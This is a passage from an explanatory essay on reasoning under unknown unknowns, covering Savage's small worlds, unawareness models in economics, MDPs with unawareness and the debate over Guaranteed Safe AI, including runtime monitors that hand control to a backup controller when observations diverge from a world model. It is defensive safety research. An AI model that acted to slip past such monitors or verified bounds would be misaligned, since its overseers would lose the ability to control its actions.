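| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Savage called a limited description like this a small world. He thought it would be ridiculous to apply the theory to a single plan for a whole life, and that even a picnic was too complicated to plan fully with it. He believed that choosing a suitable small world took judgement and experience, and that nobody could state complete rules for doing it. If the egg looks fine but carries salmonella, the table needs another column, but the theory gives the cook no reason to add it.

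A common repair is to add a "catch-all" hypothesis, meaning "none of the above". This resembles the leak term for a car that won't start, but to update the catch-all's probability, a program also needs a number for how likely the evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

In the earlier X-ray example, setting aside 1 per cent for an unlisted disease leaves 89.1 per cent for disease A and 9.9 per cent for disease B. If the unlisted disease causes the shadow in one patient in 10,000, its probability after the X-ray is 0.3 per cent, but if it causes the shadow in one patient in ten, its probability is 78 per cent. Nobody can measure the true rate without knowing what the disease is, so this probability is largely a guess. The catch-all is still useful as a reminder to investigate when every listed disease fits badly.

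Other researchers have asked how someone should revise their probabilities after learning of a new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they call reverse Bayesianism, under which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a doctor gives disease A a probability of 90 per cent and disease B 10 per cent, then hears of disease C and gives it 20 per cent. A and B share the remaining 80 per cent in the same nine-to-one ratio, so A gets 72 per cent and B gets 8 per cent.

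The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that this rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of something new can change how the old possibilities compare. If the doctor learns that half the patients diagnosed with B actually had C, the right figures become 90 per cent for A and 5 per cent each for B and C, and the ratio of A to B doubles to eighteen to one.

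Whichever view is right, these rules apply only once somebody has thought of the new disease. They also leave the doctor to decide how much probability to give C.

### An unaware agent in a standard model

Economists study unawareness, in which an agent doesn't know of a possibility and doesn't know that it doesn't know, partly because unawareness leaves gaps in contracts. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) mention a man who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid his driveway. The example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, to whom this happened.

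The standard model of knowledge is a list of states, each describing one way things could be. An event is a set of states, and an agent knows an event if it occurs in every state the agent considers possible. Dekel and colleagues proposed three axioms for unawareness:

1. Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that they don't know.
2. Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular event.
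3. Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each axiom seems reasonable, but together they rule out unawareness in the standard model. Suppose Hart is unaware of the regulation, and call that fact U.

- By axiom 3, he is unaware of U as well.
- By axiom 1, applied to U, he doesn't know that he doesn't know U.
- By axiom 2, he can't know U in any state, so "Hart doesn't know U" is true in every state on the list.
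- In the standard model, an agent knows anything that is true in every state. So Hart does know that he doesn't know U, which contradicts the second step.

The problem comes from assuming that Hart knows whatever is true in every state on the list. That would require him to understand all the states, including those that mention the regulation.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper solved this in *Interactive Unawareness* (2004, final version 2006) by using many lists, some with richer vocabularies than others. A list in Hart's vocabulary might describe the weather and the builder's prices but have no words for the regulation. An event can then be true, false or inexpressible in a given state. "Hart doesn't know U" is true only in states whose vocabulary includes the regulation, so he no longer has to know it. The last step of the contradiction fails, and all three axioms hold.

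They apply the model to the sale of a firm. The owner is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while the buyer is aware only of the innovation. Each may be glad to trade at the firm's current value without reasoning badly, since the owner can foresee only a fall in value and the buyer only a rise.

Other researchers dispute how widely the theorem applies. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that there is no reason to think standard models can't represent two of them. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model and revises the assumption that an agent knows whatever is true in every state.

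The theorem therefore limits one kind of model, and economists have found ways around it, but their solutions all depend on a modeller who knows more than the agent. An economist can describe Hart's unawareness of the regulation only by including the regulation in the model. Similarly, engineers who now know about the moon problem can model a radar computer that is unaware of the moon, but they can't write a model that lists their own omissions.

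Axiom 2 rules out only knowledge of a *particular* gap in one's awareness. Dekel and colleagues think it quite plausible that a person could know there is something they are unaware of, and such a person can look for it.

### Searching for actions nobody has listed

In *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010), Halpern, Rong and Saxena worked out when such a search can succeed. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, each of which brings some reward. Normally the agent has a full list of actions. Halpern and colleagues let it start with only some of them, just as a newcomer to a video game may not realise that moving their head in front of the camera has an effect. They also gave the agent an extra action, "explore", which may reveal a new one.

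Suppose exactly one action is missing, and it is better than the one the agent has. In one case, the chance of finding it on attempt number t, if all earlier attempts have failed, is 1/(t + 1)². The chances are 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16. To get the probability that t attempts all fail, multiply the chances of failure:

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1))

This is always more than one half. However long the agent explores, it has a better than even chance of never finding the action.

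If the chance of success falls more slowly, as 1/(t + 1), it is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. The probability that the first t attempts all fail is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1), which equals 1/(t + 1) and shrinks towards zero.

| Attempts | Still not found, if the chance falls as 1/(t + 1)² | Still not found, if it falls as 1/(t + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
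| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

In general, the answer depends on the sum of the discovery chances over an endless series of attempts. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee nearly the best possible reward, even if the agent knows how many actions exist and how good the missing one is. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, eventually learns to do nearly as well as possible, though this may take a very long time if the sum grows slowly.

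URMAX also has a rule for when to stop exploring. It adds up the chances of discovery on each attempt until the total reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With one state, a δ of 5 per cent and a constant 1 per cent chance of discovery, it explores 439 times. The rule gives an exact answer to Fodor's question of how a reasoner could know when it has considered enough, but only if the agent knows the chances of discovery.

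An agent can sometimes know its chances of discovery. Halpern and colleagues give the example of learning to fly a helicopter by trying control movements at random from a finite set, which keeps the chance of discovery constant. A committee looking for unlisted hazards doesn't know its chances. If it finds nothing in 1,000 attempts, there may be nothing left to find, or the chance of discovery may have fallen as fast as in the first case.

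Exploring is also safe in this model, because it takes time but doesn't change the agent's state. After discovering a new action, the agent has to try it many times to learn its effects. A helicopter pilot can't do this with an action that causes a crash.

### Proving safety relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. By their definition, the world model should cover *all* potential future effects relevant to the specification, which is a very demanding closed-world assumption.

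They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A simulator that learns from data and can't be inspected by anyone ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have audited rank higher, and models that someone has verified against the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The top level avoids unknown unknowns for only some kinds of claim. Engineers might prove that a program never orders more than 10 milligrams of a drug, whatever the patient is like. Whether 10 milligrams is safe depends on the patient, so proving that the dose is safe requires a world model.

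Dalrymple and colleagues expected the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. One is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is somewhat persuasive for deliberate harm, but much less so for accidents, which can happen without anyone understanding what is going on.

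Another reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 99 per cent for 10,000 steps but only 37 per cent for a million. However, the value of ε needs evidence. By the 3/n bound, it would take about three million independent steps without a mismatch to support a figure of one in a million, so the guarantee depends on the same statistics as a test drive.

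The model can also leave some things open without giving them probabilities. For example, it might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at any speed up to a sprint, and the verifier would then have to show that the car is safe for all of these movements. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls a model like this a sound overapproximation. It can be vague as long as the truth always lies within the range it allows. This handles unknown *values* of the model's variables well, but it doesn't add missing variables. A model that allows a pedestrian to be anywhere on the road may still have no way to represent one trapped under the car.

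Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Critics accept this but doubt that it helps much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach only moves the problem, since somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. But that also produces a list, and a proof covers every case within its model, not only the cases someone tried.

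Andrew Dickson notes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a new DNA sequence harmless. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

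A comment published with Dickson's article replies that the proposals include much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a guarantee is far more feasible, but it protects only against pathogens that someone has listed.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also recommends monitoring the system while it runs. If observations differ from the model's predictions, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers then only have to show, a few steps at a time, that the backup could still recover, rather than prove that the main controller is safe for years ahead. This is probably the best answer to the critics, although it works only if the mismatch affects something that the monitor measures and the backup is safe in the new situation.

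Later work is more modest in some ways. Dalrymple initially led a programme based on these ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he had dropped plans to develop specialised AI for the task because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Software is a favourable case because engineers build computers to behave as the model describes.

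Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. For scientific models, such as those of the climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, which is close to the wording Smith recommended in 1985.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should keep learning their world models while measuring how much the simplified version they reason with differs from the detailed one. This would help a model keep up with a changing world. But the error measured in familiar surroundings may be much smaller than the error in unfamiliar ones.

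### People, bridges and wires

Smith agreed that people face the same limit, since they also think in simplified models. He noted that nobody expects a person to be provably correct. An army tells soldiers to follow orders, yet it can court-martial one who follows an order to murder civilians, because everyone understands that instructions are incomplete and that people must use judgement. Smith wrote that programs had no common sense. Language models now have a good deal, so the gap between machines and people has narrowed.

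This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection only from machines, but it doesn't justify giving machines decisions that people couldn't make safely either. Smith thought a person with only seconds to decide on a nuclear launch was as worrying as a computer in the same position, and suggested slowing the weapons down. People also differ, so a colleague may notice what one person has missed, while every copy of a program will have the same gap.

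A stronger reply is that a bound may be enough. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers learned which forces mattered and built in a margin for the rest, without ever writing a complete model of a bridge.

Bridges are an easier case than AI, because rivers and lorries don't change their behaviour in response to a safety calculation. Human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they learn how cautious the cars are, which would make earlier test results misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI itself to create unprecedented situations, and say designers should assume it will. A bound for an AI system therefore needs an expiry date, and someone has to keep checking the assumptions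 behind it.

People can also change the world to fit the model. A railway keeps trains on tracks, a factory fences off its robots, and a self-driving car's operational design domain can exclude snow. Such restrictions can make an unrealistic assumption true, and they often take less work than modelling everything they exclude.

The arrangement lasts only as long as people maintain it. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires, so a designer could reasonably assume that no outsider had access. Operators later moved many of those connections to the internet, which made the assumption false. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating ARIA's tools was a formally verified firewall to secure such connections, which would help make the assumption true again.
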